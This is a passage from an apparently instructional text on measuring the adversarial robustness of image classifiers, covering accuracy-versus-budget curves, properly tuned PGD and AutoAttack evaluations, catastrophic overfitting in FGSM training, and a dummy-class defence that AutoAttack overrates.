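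The gap can also be smaller for the worse model. Convex has a smaller gap than PGD-AT (32.0 against 39.0 points), yet PGD-AT is 21 points more accurate on clean images and 14 points more accurate under attack. DeepDefense also has a smaller gap than ADP but is less accurate both on clean images and under attack. The gap equals clean accuracy times the attack success rate among initially correct images, so low clean accuracy limits how large it can be. A program that answers "cat" for every image scores 10% on ten equally common classes with or without an attacker, so its gap is zero.

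The gap is harmless when comparing attacks on one model, because clean accuracy is then the same throughout. For comparing models, a project should give both accuracies. If one model is better on clean images and the other under attack, the choice depends on how common attacks are. With a share q of inputs under attack and all errors equally costly, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

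With the figures in the table, PGD-AT has higher overall accuracy than the undefended network once about 10% of inputs are under attack. The true break-even point may be higher, because 48.3% is only an upper bound on PGD-AT's robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and errors on attacked inputs do little harm. For models that can refuse suspicious inputs, they recommend plotting the clean accuracy lost at each refusal threshold.

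### Rankings that change with ε

Even with both accuracies, a comparison at one ε can mislead. In the Minot State results, FGSM and PGD nearly agreed at both ends of the range but differed by almost 28 points at ε = 0.15. Differences between models can even change sign. These are two invented models for CIFAR-10:

| ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy of model A (%) | Accuracy of model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 80 |
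| 2/255 | 80 | 74 |
| 4/255 | 71 | 67 |
| 8/255 | 52 | 48 |
| 12/255 | 24 | 36 |
| 16/255 | 9 | 25 |
| 24/255 | 0 | 8 |
| 32/255 | 0 | 0 |

Model A is four points ahead at 8/255, but model B is 16 points ahead at 16/255. "A is more robust than B" is therefore not a fair summary of the table, and a project that tested only 8/255 would miss the reversal.

Real models behave this way too. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the results were:

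| Training method | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Certified training | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training falls from first to last among the four robust methods. At 8/255 it trails the next method by only one point, which means little, but it goes from five points ahead of certified training to 19 points behind. The attack used the software's default settings, so the accuracies are only upper bounds, and the exact perturbation sizes at which the methods change rank are uncertain.

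In theory, the robustness ranking of two models can reverse any number of times as the perturbation budget grows. The same study proves that for any two finite lists of budgets that don't overlap, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. In its toy example, both classifiers have perfect clean accuracy. At ε, the first makes no errors and the second errs on half the points. At 2ε, the first errs on every point and the second still errs on half.

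A result at the ε used in training deserves particular suspicion. Training can push the boundary just past that distance for many images, which raises accuracy at the tested budget but does little beyond it. For two networks trained at ε = 0.1, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images), the study found that the error curve changed slope at about 0.1, and described this as a possible sign of overfitting to the budget. Testing at half and twice the training budget is an easy way to look for the same pattern.

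### Producing the accuracy-versus-budget curve

The remedy is to plot accuracy under attack over a range of ε. With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the simplest method is to rerun the attack at each ε. Dong et al. and Carlini et al. instead use binary search on each image. The evaluator attacks at the middle of the range, continues in the lower half if the attack succeeds and in the upper half if it fails, and records the smallest ε that worked. For 32 levels from 1/255 to 32/255, this takes about five runs per image instead of 32.

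An altered image that fools the model at one ε also counts as a success at every larger ε, because it is within the larger limit too. The evaluator can add these successes to the results at larger ε, but should check the raw results first, because accuracy that rises with ε is a sign of a faulty attack.

A minimum-norm attack is usually more efficient. It has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

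$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that } f(x+\delta)\neq y\text{ and }x+\delta\text{ is a valid image}$$

A recent example is APGDmin, from Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. It first treats the model as linear near the image and estimates the distance to the boundary with the formula given earlier, using the gradient in place of w. It then takes gradient steps within that radius. If it finds a misclassified image, it shrinks the radius towards the smallest successful change so far. Otherwise, it expands the radius. These adjustments get smaller during the run, and at set points the attack halves its step size and restarts from its best result.

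One run gives a distance d(xᵢ) for each of the N test images, with zero for images the model already gets wrong. The whole curve follows by counting:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the distance exceeds ε and 0 otherwise. Suppose the distances for ten images, in units of 1/255, are 0, 1.5, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14 and 20. Nine are above 0, so clean accuracy is 90%. Six are above 4, four are above 8 and one is above 16, so accuracy is 60% at ε = 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255.

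Each distance comes from a search that may have missed a smaller change, so the measured curve can only lie on or above the true one. If the evaluator runs several attacks, using the smallest distance found for each image brings the curve closest to the true one. The attack's settings also affect the curve. For its ℓ2 curves, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances the size of the change against the model's confidence, and raised the number of search steps for tuning that balance from 5 to 10 because this improved the results.

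Carlini and colleagues advise extending the ε axis until accuracy reaches 0%. Measurements should be closest together where accuracy falls fastest. In the Minot State project, PGD accuracy dropped by almost 43 percentage points between ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15, with no measurement in between. Two or three more ε values in that range would have been more useful than extra ones near zero.

### Reading the curve

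The curve starts at clean accuracy and should never rise. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) introduced the term "robustness curve" and proposed replacing single-budget scores with such curves. Later work using the term plots the error rate, so those curves go up instead of down.

A comparison of two models should check whether their accuracy curves cross. In the invented table, straight lines between the measured points would cross at 9/255. Curves can also cross between two measured budgets without the measurements showing it, but a simple check can rule this out. Model B has 25% accuracy at 16/255, and model A has 24% at 12/255. Since neither curve can rise as the budget grows, B must lead everywhere between those two budgets. The same check fails between 8/255 and 12/255, so that interval would need more points.

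Accuracy at the largest values of ε is useful for checking the attack, but it may not be a fair measure of robustness. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images with different labels and found 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. No classifier can get both images right under attack once ε reaches half that distance, so some errors are unavoidable from about 0.44 on MNIST, 0.135 on CIFAR-10 and 0.035, or 9/255, on the traffic signs. These limits apply to the closest pair, so they may reduce accuracy only slightly, but they show that the same ε can be modest on one dataset and extreme on another.

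They also help to judge whether a crossing matters. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES beats PGD-AT at ε = 0.05 on CIFAR-10 but loses to it at 0.15. An ε of 0.15 is about 38/255, which is almost five times the customary 8/255 and beyond the 0.135 limit. This reversal should hardly affect the choice between the two models, whereas the reversals between 1/255 and 8/255 in the earlier table fall within the range researchers normally test.

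Each norm needs its own curve of accuracy against ε. For a linear classifier, switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 only stretches the ε axis, but the stretch factor depends on the weights, so two classifiers' curves can cross in ℓ2 without crossing in ℓ∞. For neural networks, the shape of the curve can also change.

### When one number has to do

The median minimum distance is the ε at which the curve falls to 50%, if images the model already gets wrong count as distance zero. For the ten images above, it is 6.5/255. Interpolating in the Minot State results gives about 0.13 under PGD and 0.17 under FGSM, so FGSM, the weaker attack, again makes the model look more robust.

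Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance for attacks that have no limit on perturbation size. Such attacks should always succeed eventually, so their success rate is uninformative. The median is also the better summary if a dataset has no customary ε, or if the chosen ε is so large that every model scores near zero. At 8/255, the undefended ResNet-56 has 0.0% accuracy and the JPEG defence has 3.2%, so the two look similarly weak. Their median distances are 0.002 and 0.008, which means that fooling the JPEG defence typically takes a perturbation about four times larger, though still small.

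If the threat model sets ε, accuracy at that ε is a better measure than the median distance, which depends only on where half the images fail. In the table from Dong and colleagues, RSE has a larger median distance than Convex (0.018 against 0.016), but at 8/255 Convex's accuracy is 34.3% and RSE's is only 23.5%. The median is also useless for a model with clean accuracy below 50%, because it is then zero.

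The mean distance equals the area under the accuracy curve, so it gives weight to images that are very hard to attack. If the last of the ten distances rose from 20 to 60, the mean would rise from 7.55 to 11.55 and the median would stay the same. Of the two invented models, A has the higher median (8.3/255 against 7.6/255), but B has the higher mean (9.8/255 against 8.2/255). The mean also requires a distance for every image, whereas the median can still be computed if the search fails on fewer than half of them.

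### Benchmarks built on curves

Dong and colleagues made an early case for reporting curves in a large-scale benchmark. They tested targeted and untargeted attacks under two norms and several levels of attacker knowledge, and plotted accuracy against ε and against the number of attack iterations or queries. The second kind of plot shows how much effort an attack takes. A model whose accuracy falls to 0% after 100 iterations takes more effort to attack than one that reaches 0% after ten, even though both have the same worst-case accuracy.

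In the benchmark, adversarially trained models were the most robust overall, including under a norm they had not trained for. The results also show how testing with one attack at one budget can mislead. At 8/255, ADP and PGD-AT both scored 56.0% under FGSM, but under BIM they scored 12.2% and 48.3% respectively. Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings for every model, but settings strong enough for one model may be too weak for another. The defences are also old, and several had already been broken when the benchmark came out.

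Scionis and colleagues repeated the exercise on 30 published defences, most of them more recent. They ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the standard test for image classifiers, at ten perturbation sizes and ranked the models at each size. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved at least two.

This is strong evidence that ranks at one ε are unstable, but changes in rank can exaggerate changes in robustness. At the usual ImageNet budget, three of the ten models score between 53.0% and 53.9% on 1,000 test images, so the results on a few images can change their order. Scionis and colleagues also found only one pair of models whose order under ℓ∞ reversed above the usual budget. Most rank changes under ℓ∞ therefore probably happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy still strongly affects the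 order.

Their alternative ranking scores each model by the Defense Optimality Index, which is the area under the model's curve divided by the area under the curve of an imaginary best defence. For every image, this imaginary defence has the largest distance that any of the models achieves. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, a model by Gowal and colleagues ranks first with 87.7%, ahead of two others with 83.8% and 83.7%. The single-budget ranking, by accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, puts it behind both, with 66.5% against 67.8% for each of the others.

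The index doesn't require choosing one ε, but it is still a single number. As Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, an area doesn't show whether a model is strong at small or large budgets, and the score depends on which other models are in the pool. All their attacks use gradients, so a defence that disrupts gradients could get an undeservedly high score.

Their attack ensembles use a set number of queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. On models not used to build them, the ensembles with the largest setting of 12,000 queries were on average 1.5 points stronger than AutoAttack under ℓ2 but 0.2 points weaker under ℓ∞, at the usual perturbation budgets. A project that draws its ℓ∞ curve with a minimum-norm attack should therefore also run a strong fixed-budget attack at its main ε and report the lower of the two accuracies there.

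Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries per image is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model, since more queries can only lower its curve further. This settles the comparison only under their attacks, because a stronger attack could still lower the old model's curve.

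## Running standard attacks at full strength

An accuracy curve can overstate a model's robustness if the attack used to produce it is weak. Software libraries offer FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack as ready-made functions, but Carlini and colleagues warn that the default settings come from tests on existing defences and may work badly on a new one. Changing a few arguments can often make these attacks much stronger.

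### FGSM and PGD step by step

Both attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives one number per pixel: how fast the loss rises if that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the signs of these numbers and moves every pixel by the full budget:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x),y))\big)$$

The code runs the image through the model, computes the loss against the true label, backpropagates to get the gradient, adds or subtracts ε at each pixel, and clips the result to the valid range.

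PGD repeats a smaller version of this step. It begins at a random permitted point x⁽⁰⁾ and then computes

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the image to the nearest permitted point. Under an ℓ∞ limit, Π clips each pixel to the range from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε), where x is the pixel's original value. Under an ℓ2 limit, PGD usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α. If the total change δ is then longer than ε, the code multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

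Under the Minot State settings of ε = 0.15 and α = 0.01, a grey pixel of value 0.50 can range from 0.35 to 0.65. If it starts at 0.54 and its gradient stays positive, it reaches 0.65 after 11 steps, and the projection holds it there. If the gradient changes sign before then because other pixels have changed, its value starts to fall. FGSM can't make this correction because it chooses each pixel's direction only once, at the clean image.

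The code should count an image as broken if the model misclassifies it at any step of the attack. Some implementations check only the last step, which misses images that crossed the decision boundary and then crossed back.

### Choosing the loss and the step size

PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the true label. The model computes its probabilities from logits, the raw scores for each class. If the logits for three classes are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct, cross-entropy is 0.018 and its gradient is small but usable.

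Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 changes none of its predictions, so its true robustness stays the same. But on an input where the correct class's logit originally led the next highest by 4, cross-entropy falls to about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which the computer rounds to zero together with its gradient. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose each step, and the sign of zero is zero, so it never leaves its starting point and the model looks far more robust than it is.

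A margin loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the true one, avoids this problem. Here it is −4 before the multiplication and −400 after it, and its gradient has the same signs in both cases. Neither loss is always stronger. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss, for 100 steps each on the same models. One CIFAR-10 model kept 62.71% accuracy under PGD and 73.03% under Carlini–Wagner, but a CIFAR-100 model kept 34.32% under PGD and 29.66% under Carlini–Wagner. It is safest to run both attacks and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

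Targeted attacks can help even if the threat model accepts any wrong label. Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than running one untargeted attack. Raising the score of one wrong label is a different search from lowering the score of the true label. With ten classes, targeting every wrong class takes nine runs per image.

PGD can overshoot the best perturbation if its steps are too large, but small steps need many more iterations to cross a wide range. Suppose the loss for one pixel peaks at a change of 0.03. Starting from zero with steps of 0.05, PGD alternates between 0 and 0.05 and never reaches the peak. With steps of 0.01, it gets there in three iterations.

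### Checking that PGD has converged

Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01, so no pixel could move more than 0.20 from its starting point. At ε = 0.15, the permitted range is up to 0.30 wide. With a random start, a third of mid-grey pixels begin too far from the end they are moving toward to reach it, even if their gradient never changes sign.

Pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1, so the range is only about 0.15 wide for pixels close to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are of this kind, and 20 steps are enough to cross their range once. The shortfall mainly affects the grey pixels at the edges of pen strokes. But crossing the range once may not be enough, since pixel values may need to change direction several times.

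A quick way to check the settings is to divide the total distance a pixel can travel by the width of its range. The table compares the Minot State project with two other evaluations. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* used 20 steps of 0.25ε on Fashion-MNIST, and *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used 50 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Evaluation | ε | Farthest a pixel can travel | Full width of the range (2ε) | Travel ÷ width |
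|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minot State | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Minot State | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Minot State | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Wong and colleagues | 8/255 | 100/255 | 16/255 | 6.25 |

The Minot State attack gets weaker relative to the budget as ε grows, because the steps stay the same while the range widens. This did little harm at ε = 0.30, where accuracy was already down to 0.41%. On a more robust model, the same settings could make accuracy at large ε look too high.

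A ratio above 1 still doesn't show that the attack has converged. To test convergence, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the network misclassifies more images. Suppose the Minot State network's accuracy was 31.1% with 40 steps, 30.7% with 80 and 30.7% with 160. (These three figures are invented.) The evaluator could stop and report the 80-step result. If accuracy were still falling at 160 steps, the next run should use 320.

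As a rough guide, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one grey level each, though they cite a case that needed a million. Smaller steps or a larger ε require more steps.

The step at which the attack first succeeds on each image can also help check convergence. If many images first fail in the last few steps, a longer run would probably break more images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* records this step for 3,000 images per model, to study how different models behave under attack.

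A flat curve shows only that this attack has stopped improving with this loss and step size. The evaluator should repeat the attack with a smaller step size before relying on the result.

### A claim that fell when PGD ran longer

In 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing, which adds to adversarial training a penalty that grows with the difference between a model's logits for an image and for its adversarial version. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD, up from 1.5% for the previous best defence. This was striking because most defences at the time did not work on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

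Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested the defence again later that year, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They ran PGD for many more steps under the original threat model, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. They also plotted the loss around individual images and found it bumpier than an ordinary network's. Each gradient there is informative only over a short distance, so PGD needs more steps to find an adversarial example.

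The original evaluation used the right kind of attack but stopped it too early. Doubling the number of steps a few times would probably have exposed the problem.

Adversarial logit pairing may still be useful even though the claim about it failed. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach and colleagues (2018) found that two variants that need less computation only made the attacker's search harder. But they thought adversarial logit pairing itself might add some robustness, especially when combined with standard adversarial training.

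### Random starts, counted image by image

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the model is still correct. Restarting from another random point may avoid this. Carlini and colleagues advise trying random starts at least once and note that earlier work found ten or more to be effective.

The benefit of restarts varies. Wong and colleagues compared one start with ten on four ImageNet results, using 50-step attacks on adversarially trained models, and found that the extra starts lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.14 percentage points. Restarts may matter more for a shorter attack or a model with a less smooth loss.

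To benefit from restarts, the evaluator has to combine the results for each image, counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every restart. Suppose the model classifies images A and B correctly after the first start, and B and C after the second. Two images are correctly classified in each run, but only B counts as robust because it is the only one classified correctly in both.

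Hummel and colleagues instead reported a separate average for each of their five starts at ε = 0.15. The averages alone don't reveal how many images survived all five starts, but their spread allows a rough estimate. Let pᵢ be the probability that image i survives one randomly started run. The starts for different images are independent, so the variance of the number of survivors in a run is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

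The reported standard deviation was 0.07 percentage points, or 7 of 10,000 images, so the variance is about 49. The expected number of images that survive one run but not all five is

$$\sum_i\big(p_i-p_i^5\big)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\big(1+p_i+p_i^2+p_i^3\big)$$

The last bracket is always between 1 and 4, so this number is between about 49 and 196. Taking the worst start for each image would therefore lower the accuracy from the reported mean of 32.44% to between 30.5% and 32%. Five runs give only a crude estimate of the variance, so the true reduction could be well outside this range. If the code had saved which images survived each run, an exact count would take only one more line of code.

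Later restarts also take less compute, because they only need to attack the images that survived the earlier runs. In the Minot State project, that would be about a third of the images after the first run.

On small networks, exact methods can show how much a thorough PGD run overestimates robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, which can settle whether any adversarial example exists, on two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. PGD with 50 steps and ten starts gave accuracies of 97.66% and 97.53%, while the exact method gave 96.7% and 96.8%, a difference of less than one percentage point for each network. This is reassuring, but both networks were adversarially trained and the perturbation budget was small. At ε = 0.3, the exact calculation was too slow to finish.

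### Models trained on FGSM

FGSM overstated the accuracy of the undefended Minot State network by at least 27.73 points. For a model trained on FGSM examples, the error can be much larger. Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways at ε = 8/255 and attacked them all with 50-step PGD and ten random starts:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
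| FGSM, starting from the clean image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM with a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM with a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM with a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 |

They call the failure in the first and fifth rows catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images, while the model remains robust to FGSM. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure either. The two models with 0.00% accuracy under PGD have higher clean accuracy than the PGD-trained model, and one of them has the highest in the table.

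FGSM is reliable only where the loss is close to linear, so a network trained on FGSM examples can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface so that the FGSM step no longer produces an effective attack. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) describes this second outcome, called catastrophic overfitting, in which the loss has a sharp peak along the FGSM direction. FGSM steps over the peak, but PGD with small steps can find it.

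Testing whether the full FGSM step overshoots adversarial examples takes little compute. The evaluator computes the FGSM change once, applies 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of it, and measures accuracy each time. If accuracy is lower at 40% than at 100%, for example, the full step is overshooting.

The collapse can also be abrupt as the training budget increases. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with FGSM at 6/255 have 54.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, while networks trained at 8/255 have 0.0%, despite slightly higher clean accuracy (86.6% against 85.2%).

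A random start during training often prevents the problem, but it fails at larger ε, according to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in longer training the random start only delays the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. A model could therefore be sound after 30 epochs and lose all its robustness if trained longer.

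Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that it exposes the model to a wider variety of changes, since plain FGSM moves each pixel by either zero or exactly ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues instead that the random start makes the changes smaller on average, and that a linear approximation is more accurate over smaller changes. The results of de Jorge and colleagues count against the second explanation. Their method adds random noise of up to 2ε per pixel and then takes a full FGSM step without clipping the total back to ε. This makes the changes larger on average, yet the method avoids catastrophic overfitting.

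Wong and colleagues periodically measure PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stop training when that accuracy collapses. Any project that trains with FGSM should do the same, and should test the final model with a many-step attack.

In *Adversarial Training Using FGSM Attack for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehra, Thakar and Tokekar (2026) trained small networks on mixtures of clean and FGSM images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, at ten values of ε from 0.05 to 0.5. They tested the networks only with FGSM, at the same ε as in training, yet they call the method "a practical defense strategy for secure deep learning systems" in the abstract.

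Their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose with the attack budget, which is a clear warning sign. On an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, it went from 46% at ε = 0.05 to about 71% at ε = 0.5. Clean accuracy can't exceed 100%, so accuracy on the FGSM images at ε = 0.5 must have been at least 42%. But the solid-grey attack limits true robust accuracy at that budget to 10%, so FGSM overstated robustness by at least 32 points.

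One likely explanation is label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. A network trained on such perturbations can learn to infer the label from them, and a larger ε makes this easier.

Mehra and colleagues interpret the same trend as evidence that FGSM training becomes more effective at larger ε. Their conclusion says the method remains limited against stronger multi-step attacks, but they didn't run any such attack. Running twenty steps of PGD on the trained networks would have been a quick first check.

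Their main metric is also flawed because it mixes clean and attacked images in the same proportions as the training data, so the test changes with the method. A model with 95% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under attack would score 77% on a test with 60% clean images and 61% on one with 25% clean images.

### AutoAttack

Choosing the loss, step size and number of steps by hand leaves a lot of room for error. Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to remove these choices, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. The standard version runs four attacks:

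| Attack | How it searches | Weakness it is meant to cover |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | A badly chosen step size |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | The same search, aimed at up to nine wrong classes in turn | A cross-entropy gradient that vanishes |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the nearest decision boundary, like other minimum-norm attacks | Searches that only raise the loss inside a fixed budget |
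| Square Attack | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help | Gradients that are missing or misleading |

APGD starts with a large step size. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point it has found, as APGDmin does. This lets it search widely at first and finely later.

The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, solves the scaling problem described earlier. Its untargeted form is

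$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 10, 6 and 2 with the first class correct, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −400/800, which is again −0.5.

Square Attack is the only one of the four that uses no gradients. It needs only the model's scores, so it can succeed under gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead or stall the other attacks.

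The combination is useful because the attacks differ. Carlini and colleagues point out that running several nearly identical attacks, such as BIM and PGD, adds little. Even a strong PGD run can fail on images where AutoAttack succeeds. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with the noise method of de Jorge and colleagues at 8/255, average accuracy is 48.1% under PGD with 50 steps and ten starts, but 44.4% under AutoAttack.

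Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Weak attacks are therefore a problem in peer-reviewed research as well as in student work.

AutoAttack is slow because it makes thousands of passes through the model for each image that survives. A project with little computing time can run it on 1,000 randomly chosen test images. If the measured accuracy is 50%, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, which is often much smaller than the error from a weak attack.

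### The per-image worst case

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The same rule should apply to any set of attacks an evaluator runs. For a set 𝒜 of attacks and N test images, the measured robust accuracy is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

The minimum is 1 if the model withstands every attack on image i and 0 if at least one succeeds. A common mistake is to average over the images for each attack first and then report the lowest average. That figure is always at least as high as the correct one, and often higher.

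Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. Attack A breaks 300 of them and attack B breaks 250, with 150 images common to both:

| Result for the image | Number of images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any attack | 100 |
| Broken by A only | 150 |
| Broken by B only | 100 |
| Broken by both | 150 |
| Correct under both | 500 |

The model's accuracy is 60% under attack A alone and 65% under attack B alone, but its robust accuracy is 50%, counting only images it classifies correctly under both attacks. A project that reports only its strongest single attack therefore overstates robust accuracy by ten points, because attack B, though weaker, succeeds on 100 images that A missed.

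The correction may be small in practice, since Carlini and colleagues say the strongest single attack is often very close to the per-image worst case. They still prefer the per-image figure, partly because it prevents inconclusive comparisons in which one model is better under attack X and the other under attack Y. To compute it, the evaluator only needs to save a table with one row per image and one column per attack. The same table can hold results for different random starts.

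### RobustBench as a reference point

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed budget for each dataset. It also accepts results from other attacks if they give a lower accuracy. To be listed, models must give the same output each time for the same input, have usable gradients, and make predictions without running an optimisation. AutoAttack's standard version is less reliable on models that break these rules.

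The most studied ranking is for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reported 74% accuracy under AutoAttack in this setting, about three points above the previous best. It also estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however large the models became. In a small test, human accuracy levelled off near 90% too, because some attacked images no longer matched their original labels. The ranking changes as researchers submit new models, so a project that quotes it should give the date.

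Students can also use the leaderboard to check whether their results are plausible. Training the 74% model took very large amounts of computation and data. If a small network trained for an evening appears to keep 80% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, the most likely explanation is a weak attack or a budget in the wrong units.

### A defence that AutoAttack overrates

AutoAttack's attacks all rely on the assumption that an attack succeeds when some other output exceeds the true class's output. This assumption fails for the dummy-class defences studied by Yu and colleagues. For a problem with K classes, the network has 2K outputs, one for each real class and one for its dummy. Training steers adversarial examples of a class towards its dummy. The model then converts any dummy label it predicts back to the real one, so a cat image classified as "dummy cat" still counts as a cat.

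Suppose an altered cat image has a logit of 5 for "cat", 6 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog", the strongest wrong class. An ordinary attack uses the margin between "cat" and the largest other output, which is 5 − 6 = −1. This negative margin meets the attack's objective, but the model still answers "cat" because "dummy cat" counts as "cat". The relevant margin is max(5, 6) − 4 = 2, so the image is still some way from a real error.

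The attack that Yu and colleagues designed for these defences, DAWA, pushes down both safe outputs at once. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy terms, one for the real class and one for its dummy, with the weight on the real class set to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_{\text{real}}-z_{\text{dummy}})}}$$

The constant c controls how heavily the attack weights the larger of the two. With c = 2 and the logits above, w is about 0.12, so 88% of the weight goes to "dummy cat". The attack also divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, which counters the rounding errors that can spoil cross-entropy gradients.

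Yu and colleagues tested three versions of the defence on each of two datasets at 8/255. Each version adds dummy classes to a different form of adversarial training:

| Dataset and training method | Clean (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) | DAWA, 100 steps (%) | DAWA, 1,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 88.81 | 62.71 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65 | 57.81 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
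| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 89.51 | 63.80 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 70.71 | 29.56 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73 | 34.32 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 72.29 | 30.73 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

The 1,000-step version also targets individual wrong classes. AutoAttack overstated robustness by 10 to 29 points. It also misranked the three CIFAR-10 models, with MART appearing weakest under AutoAttack but strongest under DAWA. On the first model, three steps of DAWA lowered accuracy more than all of AutoAttack did, so AutoAttack's extra computation does not make up for using a less suitable loss.

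The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's table and chart disagree. For DAWA on the first model, the table gives 32.01% and 29.52%, while the chart gives 35.60% and 26.42%. Both pairs are far below the model's AutoAttack score. They are also below the 50.69% that Wong and colleagues measured for ordinary PGD training, although that figure comes from a different network and a PGD attack.

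A simpler fix would be to wrap the model so that it returns K outputs, each the larger of a real class's output and its dummy's. The predictions stay the same, and AutoAttack then uses the correct margin. It may still be weaker than DAWA, because the gradient of a maximum passes through only one of the two outputs at a time. Yu and colleagues found that their attack weakened when they made c so large that it switched abruptly between the two.

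## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

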